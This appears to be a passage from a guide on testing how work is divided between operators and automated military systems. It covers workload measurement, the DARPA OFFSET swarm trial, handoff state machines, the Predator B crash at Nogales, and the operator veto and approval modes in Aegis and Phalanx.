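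Some simulations also estimate how demanding each moment is, which utilisation can't measure. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a program that does this, IMPRINT Pro. The analyst enters when each task starts and stops and rates its demands on sight, hearing, speech, thought, touch, and large and small movements. A conversation, for instance, is rated 4.0 for speech. The program combines the ratings of simultaneous tasks and classes a total of 60 or more as overload. Its models are fixed in advance and don't adjust to unexpected situations, so the results depend on whether the analyst included the tasks that matter.

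### Supervising several machines

Some allocations give one operator several robots or drones to direct. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. A robot's complete cycle consists of one period of each, so it takes up this share of the operator's attention:

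attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

If each robot takes a sixth of the operator's attention, six robots take all of it. The number one person can handle, called the fan-out, is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose the base buys patrol drones that each need 20 seconds of instructions and then fly usefully for 100 seconds. The attention demand is 20 ÷ 120, so the fan-out is six. While the operator instructs one drone, the other five are flying.

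A stopwatch can measure how long an operator presses buttons, but the operator also spends part of the interaction looking and thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore calculate interaction time from two things they can measure. They divide activity time, which is how long a robot keeps working on its instructions, by fan-out, which is the number of robots an operator can keep busy. If each patrol drone stays active for 120 seconds and operators in a trial can keep only four busy, each drone takes 30 seconds of attention. If the tester had timed only the instructions and recorded 20 seconds, that measurement would have missed 10 seconds of looking and thinking.

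Six drones would also keep the operator busy for every second, with a utilisation of exactly 1. Two drones will sometimes need instructions at once, and one of them has to wait. Mary Cummings and colleagues, who study the supervision of unmanned vehicles, later added waiting time to the calculation:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the patrol drones wait an average of 30 seconds, the estimate falls from six to 100 ÷ (20 + 30) + 1, which is three. Waiting time depends on how many drones the operator has, so a tester has to measure or simulate it at the proposed number and can't reuse a figure from a trial with two drones.

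The fan-out formula fits patrol drones better than the base's main task. A patrol drone waiting for instructions creates no more work until it gets them, so the queue can't grow beyond the number of drones, whereas hostile tracks keep arriving however far behind the operator is. The formula also assumes that the robots work independently, but in practice they may get in each other's way.

### One commander and a swarm of a hundred

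DARPA tested much larger groups in its OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). In the final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one commander at a time directed ground robots and small drones through a virtual-reality headset. The swarm searched a mock town for coded tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosive devices, civilians and intelligence. Adams and colleagues, who report on the exercise, conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

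Two commanders took turns, and both had helped develop the system. The team collected workload data on twelve shifts. On eight of them, the commander worked at the training site, mostly with a mix of real and simulated vehicles. On the other four, the commander worked in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles because it was raining. The swarm on the visitors' day described below had 91 real vehicles, and 30 simulated ones joined later.

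The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes. If each of 100 vehicles needed new instructions every 15 minutes, the fan-out formula would give the commander only about 9 seconds for each, even with no waiting. That is too little time to choose a vehicle, give it a destination and check its progress. The commander instead issued group commands such as "surveil this building", and the software chose suitable vehicles and planned their routes. One mission plan used eight commands to launch all 91 real vehicles. The 9-second limit therefore didn't apply, and the commander's workload depended more on the number of commands the mission needed than on the number of robots.

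Commanders sometimes had to pick vehicles themselves. On some shifts, safety staff were standing in the launch area, and the software would assign real drones as readily as simulated ones. One commander therefore had to select the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the staff, and described feeling "red lined". Vehicles also blocked each other after large launches. The software resolved many of these blockages, but the commander sometimes had to nudge vehicles or send them elsewhere.

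To measure workload, the team fitted the commander with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A separate meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these readings into a workload estimate, on a scale where 60 or more meant overload and 25 or less meant too little load. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) showed overload and none showed too little load. The paper gives the overload figure as 3.2 per cent, which is 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates rather than by the total.

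Workload was at times much heavier than that average. On a day when distinguished visitors came to watch, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16.2 per cent of estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload. The share then fell to 4.7 per cent. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing. The team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to get it to accept commands. This overload lasted longer than any during the launch of 91 real vehicles.

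Problems with the measurements could have made the result too high or too low. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used an average from an IMPRINT Pro model as the commander's visual workload. A constant figure can't show peaks, and one commander considered sight the largest part of the load. The noise meter kept failing, and the team had no usable speech data for six of the twelve shifts. But stress raised heart rate and breathing, which made physical workload look higher than it was. The algorithm was also trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft, so the exact share of time in overload is less reliable than the rises and falls within a shift.

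The phrase "a single human" also needs qualifying, because other team members changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the software that passed commands to the vehicles and suggested which buildings to search. The experimenter relayed radio messages to and from the commander. Even so, both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, especially when one person switched quickly between asking for information and assigning new tasks. A task allocation that included only the commander and the swarm would omit the people who helped and the effort of working with them.

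The exercise is good evidence that a trained developer can direct a large group of robots with group commands and a support crew. It is weaker evidence about the base, because the swarm's cameras read tags chosen for being easy to recognise, whereas the base's operator spends most of the time checking whether software has recognised an object correctly. Adams and colleagues expect that more recognition errors could increase the commander's workload, but they did not measure by how much.

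### Measuring workload in trials

Few test teams will have a workload algorithm and a chest-strap sensor. They can start by measuring how many tracks the operator checked, how late and how accurately. But these measures of performance can stay level while the operator approaches the limit of their capacity. An operator who checks every track with effort to spare gets the same score as one who could not have checked another.

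A secondary task can distinguish between them. The tester asks the operator to press a button when a small lamp lights up, but only if the main work permits. As the main work takes more of the operator's attention, the operator responds to the lamp more slowly and sometimes not at all. At the base, the reaction time might rise from half a second on a quiet night to three seconds at four tracks a minute, well before the operator misses a track. The lamp itself adds work, so the tester should also run the trial without it. It is less intrusive to use a task the operator already has, such as acknowledging a routine radio check.

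Testers also ask operators how hard they worked. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire for this purpose. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The resulting index has six scales, each running from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, the operator also compares the scales in pairs and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times a scale wins becomes its weight:

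overall workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

Suppose the base's operator rates time pressure at 90 (weight 5), mental demand at 80 (weight 4), effort at 70 (weight 3), performance at 40 (weight 2), frustration at 50 (weight 1), and physical demand at 10 (weight 0). The overall score is the weighted average, 74. The separate ratings are more useful to a designer, because high time pressure suggests moving a task to someone else, while high mental demand with little time pressure might call for a clearer display.

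The NASA-TLX has no built-in threshold for unacceptable workload, so a tester learns more by comparing the same operators' scores under two task allocations. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, also review problems with how researchers define mental workload and use the scale. A team should therefore decide what it means by workload before the trial, rather than leave the definition to the questionnaire.

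Ratings given after a shift also depend on memory. An operator who fills in the form after two hours has to combine a five-minute crisis and a long quiet period in one rating. The OFFSET team tried to avoid this by asking for ratings about every ten minutes during the shift. At one point on the visitors' day, the commander's own ratings came to 39 out of 100 while the sensors gave 61, which counted as overload. The next day, the experimenter was distracted during a period of high workload and missed a planned question. Ratings collected during the work can therefore be missing for the periods when they are most needed.

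Pilots often rate workload on scales with a decision tree. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reproduces one, the Bedford scale. The pilot first answers whether they could complete the task, then whether the workload was tolerable, and then whether it was satisfactory without reduction. The answers lead to a rating from 1, for insignificant workload, to 10, for an abandoned task. The steps between ratings are not equal in size, so a 6 doesn't mean twice as much work as a 3, and averaging the ratings can mislead. The magazine adds that nobody has yet developed a scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI. Existing scales rate how the pilot and aircraft perform together, and a skilled pilot can make up for poor automation.

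The CDAO advises testers against a similar instrument, the Modified Cooper-Harper scale, which derives from a scale for rating how an aircraft handles. An older study, *Decision Tree Rating Scales for Workload Estimation*, recommends it for general use. The study varied pilots' workload in two aircraft-simulator experiments and compared the scale with five new ones, including a version without the decision tree. A new scale might be more sensitive in one experiment, but the Modified Cooper-Harper scale was more consistently sensitive. That result is a reason to trust the scale to register a change in workload. However, someone testing an allocation also needs to know which task caused the change, and a single rating can't identify it.

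A record of the work is needed even when operators fill out a questionnaire. *Surveys in Operational Test & Evaluation* (Grier, 2015) distinguishes what surveys can measure about how people and systems work together from what they cannot. At the base, operators can best report how rushed they felt, while the system's logs are a better source for how long each track waited.

### Too little to do

The same allocation that overloads the operator at peak times may leave them almost nothing to do for the rest of the shift. On the base's quiet night, one track arrives every ten minutes, and checking it takes just over 1 per cent of the operator's time. Adams and colleagues note that performance tends to decline when workload is too low as well as when it is too high. Bored operators may no longer know what the automation is doing, and attention fades over long watches.

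Averages can hide both problems at once. Suppose the base has 55 quiet minutes and then five minutes at the original peak, with the operator still answering the radio. The operator has too little to do for most of the hour and too much at the end, but utilisation over the whole hour is about 0.1, which suggests plenty of spare time. A tester should therefore report utilisation minute by minute.

A second operator at the base would reduce peak workload but leave each operator with even less to do on quiet nights. Feigh and Pritchett compare teams staffed for peak workload to a fire station, which needs enough people for an emergency even though they rarely all go out together. The program could give both operators useful work that they can drop immediately, such as updating the list of friendly flights.

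The division of work could also change with the workload. Adams and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which people supervised a simulated aircraft while a system estimated their workload in real time and adjusted how much the automation did. Overall task performance improved. The OFFSET results can't show whether a similar arrangement would help on a quiet watch, because the algorithm never rated the commanders as underloaded. To find out, a tester at the base would need to begin with an hour in which almost nothing happens, then send six tracks a minute without warning and measure the first few minutes after they start separately.

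## How a task passes between machine and operator

The software may suddenly have to give a task back to the operator after a quiet hour. At the invented base, for example, heavy rain might degrade the radar picture until the software can no longer aim the gun accurately. The operator can aim in manual mode, but first has to find out where the gun is pointing, which drone it was following and how close that drone is.

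In *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (2003), the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki distinguishes trading control, where either the person or the machine performs the task at any moment, from sharing control, where both work on it at once. At the base, the operator and the software would trade control if the software gave the operator the whole job of aiming. They would share control if the software kept steadying the barrel against recoil while the operator steered.

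Sharing control keeps the operator steering, so they are already engaged in the task when conditions get worse. But a miss is harder to explain, because both the operator's movement and the software's correction affected the shot. An operator who doesn't understand the correction may also push against it. Shared control still needs a plan for handoffs, because if the steadying software fails, the operator suddenly has the whole task.

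### From trigger to fallback

A handoff starts with a trigger, an event that makes the current arrangement unsuitable. At the base, the trigger occurs when the software's aiming error passes a limit. If the designer sets that limit at the point where the gun already misses, the operator will receive the task too late to act.

The software then alerts the operator with a sound it uses for nothing else and a message that names the task. The operator may be halfway through checking a track and takes 2 seconds to look up. (All times here are invented.) The console then shows the gun's direction, the drone it was following, the seconds until that drone arrives and the reason for the handoff. The software can send all this in milliseconds, but the operator needs 4 seconds to take it in.

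The operator accepts by squeezing a switch on the hand control, which takes another second. Until then the software keeps the task and performs it as well as it can. It must not treat a lack of response as acceptance, because the operator may have left the console.

Both sides then need confirmation of who holds the task. American flight instructors teach pilots to confirm this aloud. The pilot handing over control says "you have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "you have the flight controls". The repetition confirms to the second pilot that the first has heard the answer and let go.

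The operator now controls the gun but needs about 3 seconds to steady their aim. If nobody accepts control, the system needs a fallback. At the base, the gun stops firing and a horn calls a second soldier.

The whole handoff takes 10 seconds, while checking a track takes 8. Even with someone else answering the radio, one handoff a minute would raise the operator's peak utilisation from 0.8 to about 0.97. Taking over the gun is also too slow to stop a wrong engagement that the software has already announced, because the gun fires 6 seconds after the announcement. The operator therefore needs a way to stop the gun without taking it over.

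### The handoff as a state machine

Engineers can write such a sequence as a state machine, which lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. This state machine covers aiming and firing the gun.

| State | Who holds the task | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Software | Aiming error passes its limit, or the operator asks for the gun | Offered |
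| Offered | Software | Operator accepts within 8 seconds | Settling |
| Offered | Software | 8 seconds pass without acceptance | Safe |
| Settling | Operator | 3 seconds pass | Manual |
| Manual | Operator | Operator offers the gun back | Returning |
| Returning | Operator | Software accepts within 2 seconds | Automatic |
| Returning | Operator | 2 seconds pass without acceptance | Manual |
| Any state except Safe | As before | Console and gun lose contact for 1 second | Safe |
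| Safe | Software, which cannot fire | Crew resets the system | Automatic |

A tester can check three properties of this design. Exactly one party must hold the task at all times. Every request must end in acceptance or a fallback within a set time. Both parties must display the same holder, except during the fraction of a second a message takes to arrive.

Every row of the table names one holder, so the table satisfies the first property. The equipment may still violate it, because the console and the gun have separate computers and each may keep its own record of the holder. The traces below show how an implementation could break each property.

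| Property | Trace that breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0 s: software offers the gun. 3 s: operator accepts, and the console records the operator as holder. 3.5 s: the acceptance has not reached the gun, which lets the software fire. | Two holders |
| Every request ends in time | 0 s: software offers the gun. 7 s: operator presses "remind me later", which restarts the 8-second count. 14 s and 21 s: operator presses it again. | The software is still aiming badly after 21 seconds |
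| Same holder displayed | 0 s: software offers the gun. 4 s: operator accepts. 9 s: contact fails. 10 s: the gun goes to Safe. 14 s: the console still shows "operator". | The operator pulls the trigger and nothing happens |

The opposite of the first fault, in which the software gives up control of the gun when it makes the offer, is just as dangerous because nobody controls the gun until the operator accepts. The designer can prevent both by having only the gun's computer determine who has control and having the console display whatever that computer last reported. To prevent the second fault, the designer can remove the reminder button or stop it from restarting the count.

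With six states, a computer can try every order of events, including ones nobody would think to test, such as the operator offering the gun back just as contact fails. But a system can pass all these checks and still hand over a task in a way that wrecks the machine.

### The Predator at Nogales

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft also called the MQ-9, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, during a night patrol for US Customs and Border Protection. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground station at an army airfield. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a handoff between two consoles, with the same pilot at both.

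The consoles were nearly identical. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each had a lever whose function depended on what the console controlled. On the console flying the aircraft, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris. The middle position locked the iris, and operators usually left the lever there.

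Some time after 3 a.m., the pilot's lower screen went blank and came back with frozen data, so he decided to fly from the camera console. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat and for matching the new console's levers to the old one's before the switch. He skipped both steps and told investigators that he had been in a hurry. Control passed at 3:32:57. A lever on the new console was in its middle position, which now meant "no fuel", and the engine stopped. An engine-out warning appeared four seconds after the transfer.

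The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, reports that the camera console wasn't showing the engine data that normally appeared on the head-up display and turned red when something was wrong. A lower display mixed the engine warning with others in no order of urgency, and every fault set off the same tone. A technician heard the tone and thought the satellite link had failed. According to the technician, the pilot concluded that the second console had frozen too.

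The NTSB judged that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. The ground station received its last data two minutes after the warning, so he had some time to intervene but no clear sign of what to do. The aircraft came down at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

The transfer of control over the base's gun would have passed the first two checks. One console had control before 3:32:57, the other had it afterwards, and no request was left unanswered. But the situation was not transferred properly, because the new console's settings took effect before anyone had compared them with the old ones. A tester therefore also needs to check for a fourth property, that the transfer does not by itself change what the machine is doing. The base's gun should accept the operator's hand control only when that control is set to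 the direction the gun is already pointing.

After the accident, designers proposed a similar block for the Predator that would prevent a transfer while the two consoles' lever settings did not match. The NTSB had not received enough detail to assess the proposal. Such a block could cause problems if the first console has frozen and can no longer report its settings correctly. Comparing the second console's lever settings with what the aircraft is doing might be safer.

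The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. The border agency had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the station. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, and 27 on the Predator B. The NTSB also found that he had not completed the ground or flight training on handover procedures.

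But pilot error only partly explains the crash. In 2004 the engine of a very similar aircraft had stopped after a Coast Guard crew switched operating positions, though the crew was able to restart it. The Predator's consoles had also frozen often, 16 times since December 2005 according to the brief, and nine times in the three months before the crash according to the letter. Two of the freezes came just before the accident flight, and a technician cleared them by swapping processor cards between the consoles. The NTSB warned that this might move the fault to the backup.

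### When the data link fails

As a fallback, the crew at Nogales then switched off the ground equipment that communicated with the aircraft, so that it would follow its lost-link profile, a flight path stored on board for use when the data link fails. When a link is lost, every task passes to the machine without anyone offering or accepting the handoff, and the operator may be unable to see what the machine is doing.

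According to the NTSB, a Predator that lost its link would normally turn to a preset heading, climb at full power for 51 seconds and fly to a point 2.5 nautical miles away. It would then follow a programmed route until the crew restored contact. If they never did, it could not land and would crash somewhere along the route when its fuel ran out.

All of this assumed a working engine. The aircraft began the profile, but it was gliding and sank below the ground antenna's line of sight. It had already shut down its backup satellite link to save its battery, and its automatic ignition worked only when the satellite system did. The failed handoff had therefore disabled both the backup link and the automatic ignition. Testers won't find this kind of fault if they cut the link only to a vehicle that is otherwise working, so some trials should combine a lost link with another failure.

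The stored instructions were also out of date. The lost-link procedure called for a climb to 15,000 feet, but another pilot had programmed an initial altitude of 9,000 feet when setting up the mission. The NTSB found that nobody had raised the setting as the aircraft moved to a new area, and that pilots didn't know what path it would fly first. The border agency had also changed some of the routes without telling air traffic controllers, who can plan around an out-of-contact aircraft only if they know what it will do.

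Newer vehicles may carry on with the mission when they lose communications. Saronic, which makes drone boats for the US Navy, says in MarineLink's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026) that its boats navigated safely even with communications disabled. Saronic ran and paid for the test itself. Its claim also concerns navigation, which is usually less dangerous to continue without communications than operating a gun.

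In the base's state machine, the gun goes to Safe whenever it loses contact with the console for a second. This protects friendly aircraft, because nobody can veto a shot while the link is down, but it also lets an attacker disable the gun by jamming the link. If the gun kept firing instead, the same jamming would remove the operator's veto and move the operator from on the loop to out of the loop. The commander should choose between these two responses before an attack, because the link may fail during one.

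Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets after losing contact with their operators. These weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The base's gun selects its own targets, so its designer cannot simply apply that rule.

An unreliable link can also make it impossible to confirm, at either end, who holds a task. If the console sends an acceptance and receives no reply, either the acceptance or the reply may have been lost. Further confirmations can be lost too, so no number of messages can guarantee that both ends agree. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. The console should therefore show the holder as "unknown" once reports from the gun stop.

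### A drone boat under tow

On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy test in California, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone accelerated past it and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain, who was not seriously injured, from the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

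The journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). The drones left the harbour with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. An operator on the dock then accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock on that mode. The mode came on, along with a rule to stay 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible while the drone was tied to the towboat. The captain had no way to take control.

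If Manson's account is right, the software took over the drone's steering, and no offer, alert or acceptance reached the person most at risk. The captain had good reason to think the drone would follow the rope. The changes Manson reports would address this directly. The boats got a physical button to block accidental commands, and they now prominently display their current mode.

Other evidence suggests those changes may not be enough. In an August 2025 Reuters report, Jeans cites an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed both human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. A button cannot fix that communication problem. Jeans also describes a July collision in which one drone boat hit another that had stalled, but the account doesn't establish who or what was controlling either boat.

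### Who may start a handoff

The operator on the dock could start a handoff that the captain could neither see nor refuse. Every design therefore needs a rule about who may start one. The operator decides when tasks move in adaptable automation, while the machine decides in adaptive automation, based on an event such as a sensor failure or a measurement such as the operator's workload.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue for leaving the decision with the operator. They propose a "playbook" borrowed from team sports, where a captain calls a named play and the players already know most of the details. The operator can call a play in a word or two, or add instructions when the situation needs them. At the base, "guard the north fence" might put the software in charge of identification, ranking and firing in that sector.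 On a day with friendly flights, the operator could add "ask me before each shot". The swarm commanders' order to "surveil this building" worked similarly.

Calling a play still takes attention, and operators most need help when they have the least attention to spare. Miller and Parasuraman argue that, for the same team performance, the operator must either do more work to manage the automation or accept that it will behave less predictably.

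Adaptive automation saves the operator that work. It can also improve performance, as it did in the laboratory experiment in which a system adjusted its help to the operator's estimated workload. But such a system can keep passing a task back and forth. Suppose the base's software answers routine radio calls whenever the operator's utilisation passes 0.8, and gives them back when it falls below 0.8. Taking the calls lowers utilisation, so the software gives them back, which raises utilisation again. A designer can prevent this by using two thresholds, perhaps 0.8 for taking the calls and 0.5 for returning them.

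Inagaki argues that the machine must sometimes take control without waiting for permission. One of his examples is an airliner that loses an engine during its take-off run. Above a certain speed, the crew can no longer count on stopping before the end of the runway. If the engine fails just below that speed, a pilot who hesitates may no longer be able to stop in time. Inagaki modelled the choice mathematically, allowing for false alarms and hesitation, and found that neither the pilot nor the computer should have the final decision in every case.

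The argument for letting software take over from an operator is strong when three things are true: the operator cannot act in time, delay does more harm than a wrong action, and the software is reliable in that particular situation. When a drone is three seconds from the base's fuel store, the operator certainly cannot act in time. Reliability is much harder to establish, because a tester would need evidence from the kind of hurried, cluttered moment in which the software would take over.

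The main objection is that the machine can surprise the operator. *Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes pilots who did not understand what their aircraft's automation was doing or why. An operator who doesn't know that the machine has taken over will act as though it hasn't. At the base, the operator might swing the gun towards a second drone while the software swings it back to the first.

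Inagaki and his colleagues added a level to the ten-level scale of automation to address this problem. At level 6.5, the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it, with no time for a veto. The operator is less likely to be confused but has no say in the decision. That may be acceptable for an aircraft braking on a runway, but with a gun that could hit a friendly drone, it removes the protection that the 6-second veto was meant to provide.

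The base could let either the operator or the software start a handoff, but give them different powers. The operator could take control of the gun at any time. The software could offer control to the operator at any time, but could take it back without permission only in conditions that the commander had approved and the testers had tried. If both made a request at the same instant, the operator's would take priority. This arrangement needs more testing than one in which only the operator can start a handoff, because each side can interrupt the other.

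### How long people take to take over

The 8 seconds the base allows for acceptance is an invented figure. A real program would need measurements, and most research on this comes from cars that drive themselves until they need the driver. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Take-over time usually runs from the car's request, or from the hazard itself, to the driver's first action. It averaged about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from under 1 second to almost 20.

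Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they had been holding a device such as a phone or doing another task that needed their eyes. Sounds and vibrations worked better than a purely visual request, which is especially relevant to the base, where the operator spends most of a busy shift looking at a screen full of symbols.

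Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with longer average times had more variation between drivers. An average can therefore hide the people who take too long. As an invented example, suppose the base runs 20 trial handoffs. In 17 of them, operators accept after an average of 5 seconds, and in the other three they take 12, 15 and 20 seconds. The overall average is 6.6 seconds, which is within the 8-second limit, but three handoffs exceed the limit and end in the fallback. A tester should report how many handoffs miss the limit, and the test design should set how many trials are needed to estimate that share.

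People can take much longer when there is no urgency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers asked to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some of this difference reflects choice, because a driver with no reason to hurry may finish a sentence or check the mirrors first. Using the 2.7-second average in a military program would mean assuming that its operators are as able and motivated to respond quickly as drivers facing a hazard.

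Operators also take their first action well before they have good control. In *Transition to Manual*, a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. A tester at the base who stopped the clock when the operator squeezed the switch would miss the period in which the operator aims badly.

Weaver and DeLucia (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed the timing and quality of takeovers in 51 experiments. Drivers performed worse when they had been doing something else, particularly if it used the same senses or movements as driving. There was only weak evidence that shorter warnings impaired performance. Displays that gave drivers extra information during the takeover had no measurable effect, which is a reason for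 the base to test whether the screen that explains the situation to the operator helps.

The takeover times measured in driving studies don't carry over to military crews. A driver who looks up sees the road and usually has to choose between steering and braking. The base's operator has to work out the positions and identities of several drones from a screen, remember which flights are friendly and decide whether firing is permitted, which would tend to make takeovers slower. Military crews also train together and can rehearse the same handoff many times, which should make them faster. Nobody can tell from driving studies which effect is larger. An enemy, unlike a road hazard, can also choose to attack when the crew is busiest.

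The findings about what speeds people up or slows them down are more likely to transfer, since soldiers also must move their eyes and hands from one task to another, but even these need checking with the actual crew. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook on autonomous systems that its models and measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are not yet comprehensive or mature. A program therefore has to set its own time limit for a handoff, based on how quickly the threat develops, and measure whether its operators can aim the gun properly within that limit.

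## Where an operator can approve, stop or take over

An operator at the invented base needs 10 seconds to take over the gun, which is too slow to prevent a shot the software has already announced. The operator can intervene more quickly by pressing a stop button, withholding permission where the software has to ask for it, or barring the gun from part of the sky before the shift begins. Each works at a different moment and requires the operator to know different things.

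### From the first limits to the off switch

| Intervention | What the operator must know | What the machine does if nobody responds | When it becomes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set before the mission | Where friendly forces and civilians will be, and what the software can't recognise | Works within the existing limits | When the situation changes faster than anyone can change the limits |
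| Approval of each action | Whether this target is the right one and the rules permit the attack | Holds fire | When the threat has already done its damage |
| Veto within a delay | That an attack is coming, and what is wrong with it | Attacks | When the delay ends |
| Abort after launch | Where the weapon is and what it is heading for | Continues the attack | When nobody can divert or destroy the weapon in time |
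| Deactivation of the whole system | That the fault goes beyond one target, and what the unit loses without the system | Keeps operating | When the shots that matter are already in the air |

Suppose a neighbouring unit's survey drone strays from its planned route and the base's software labels it hostile. The times below are invented and measured from when the radar detects the drone.

| Time | What happens | What the operator can still do |
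|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | The commander bars the gun from firing over a road where the unit often flies | Ask for a wider no-fire area |
| 0 seconds | The software labels the drone hostile | Enter it as a friendly flight, which takes 12 seconds |
| 20 seconds | The software announces the engagement | Press stop |
| 26 seconds | The gun begins a 2-second burst | Stop the rest of the burst |
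| 28 seconds | The last rounds are in the air | Nothing |

The off switch works throughout, but restarting the gun takes 90 seconds. The commander has also set up an approval zone along the friendly flight route. If the drone is inside that zone at 20 seconds, the software prompts the operator for approval instead of announcing an engagement, and the gun fires only if the operator approves.

Limits set in advance protect people even when the operator isn't watching, but whoever sets them has to predict the mission. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians on 6 July 2026, may be an example. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises a New York Times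 investigation which found that people directed the drone to the station and software then selected the specific target, probably propane tanks. If that account is right, the last identifiable human decision was to send the drone to the station.

If the gun needs an operator's approval to fire, it holds fire when the operator is overloaded. This protects friendly drones but lets hostile ones through. An approval can also go out of date. If a friendly drone flies behind the target three seconds after the operator approves, the approval no longer covers the shot, so the designer should make approvals expire after a few seconds.

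When an operator has a veto, the gun fires unless the operator stops it, whereas a gun that requires approval doesn't fire until the operator gives it. With a veto, the log looks the same whether the operator checked the target and agreed or wasn't paying attention, so a tester can't use a low number of vetoes as evidence that someone was supervising.

Whether an operator can abort an attack after launch depends on the weapon. An operator can't recall a bullet, but can turn away an interceptor drone if it has a data link and somewhere safe to go. Deactivation works on any weapon but also stops the engagements that were going well. An operator at the base who has found one wrong label among six tracks will hesitate to disable the gun for 90 seconds during an attack. The decision is much easier if the operator has a button that cancels a single engagement.

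### Aegis and Phalanx

One weapon can combine many of these arrangements. Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships with radar and missiles, has let its crews choose between modes for decades. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) lists four.

| Aegis mode | Division of work |
|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The crew works with the system to decide when to fire and at what |
| Automatic special | The crew sets priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the system decides how to carry them out |
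| Automatic | The system works without the crew but keeps them informed |
| Casualty | The system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit |

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives a more detailed account in *Army of None* (2018), with somewhat different names for the modes. Crews write rules, called doctrine statements, that combine features such as a target's speed, altitude and heading. They can set a different level of control for each rule, so the same ship might fire automatically at a fast, low object that resembles a missile but require approval to fire at anything that resembles an aircraft. A key-operated switch can stop the ship's weapons from firing regardless of the software's commands.

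A crew can also interrupt some shots after launch. In the last part of their flight, the older Standard missiles on Aegis ships home in on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target. If the crew stops illuminating the target, the missile loses its guidance.

Phalanx is a radar-guided rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles that get past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode against air targets, it searches, picks a target, fires and checks the result. In manual mode, it does everything up to the shot and then recommends firing, and the operator has to press a button to fire. Later versions have a thermal camera that lets the operator find and track small boats. The crew also has a control for holding fire. The US Army put a land version on bases in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. The designers made its rounds destroy themselves in the air if they miss, because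 nobody can recall them once they are fired.

Phalanx has an automatic mode because the gun works at short range. US officials told CNN that the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx in January 2024 to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers a mile in 6 seconds, the same length as the veto period invented for the base.

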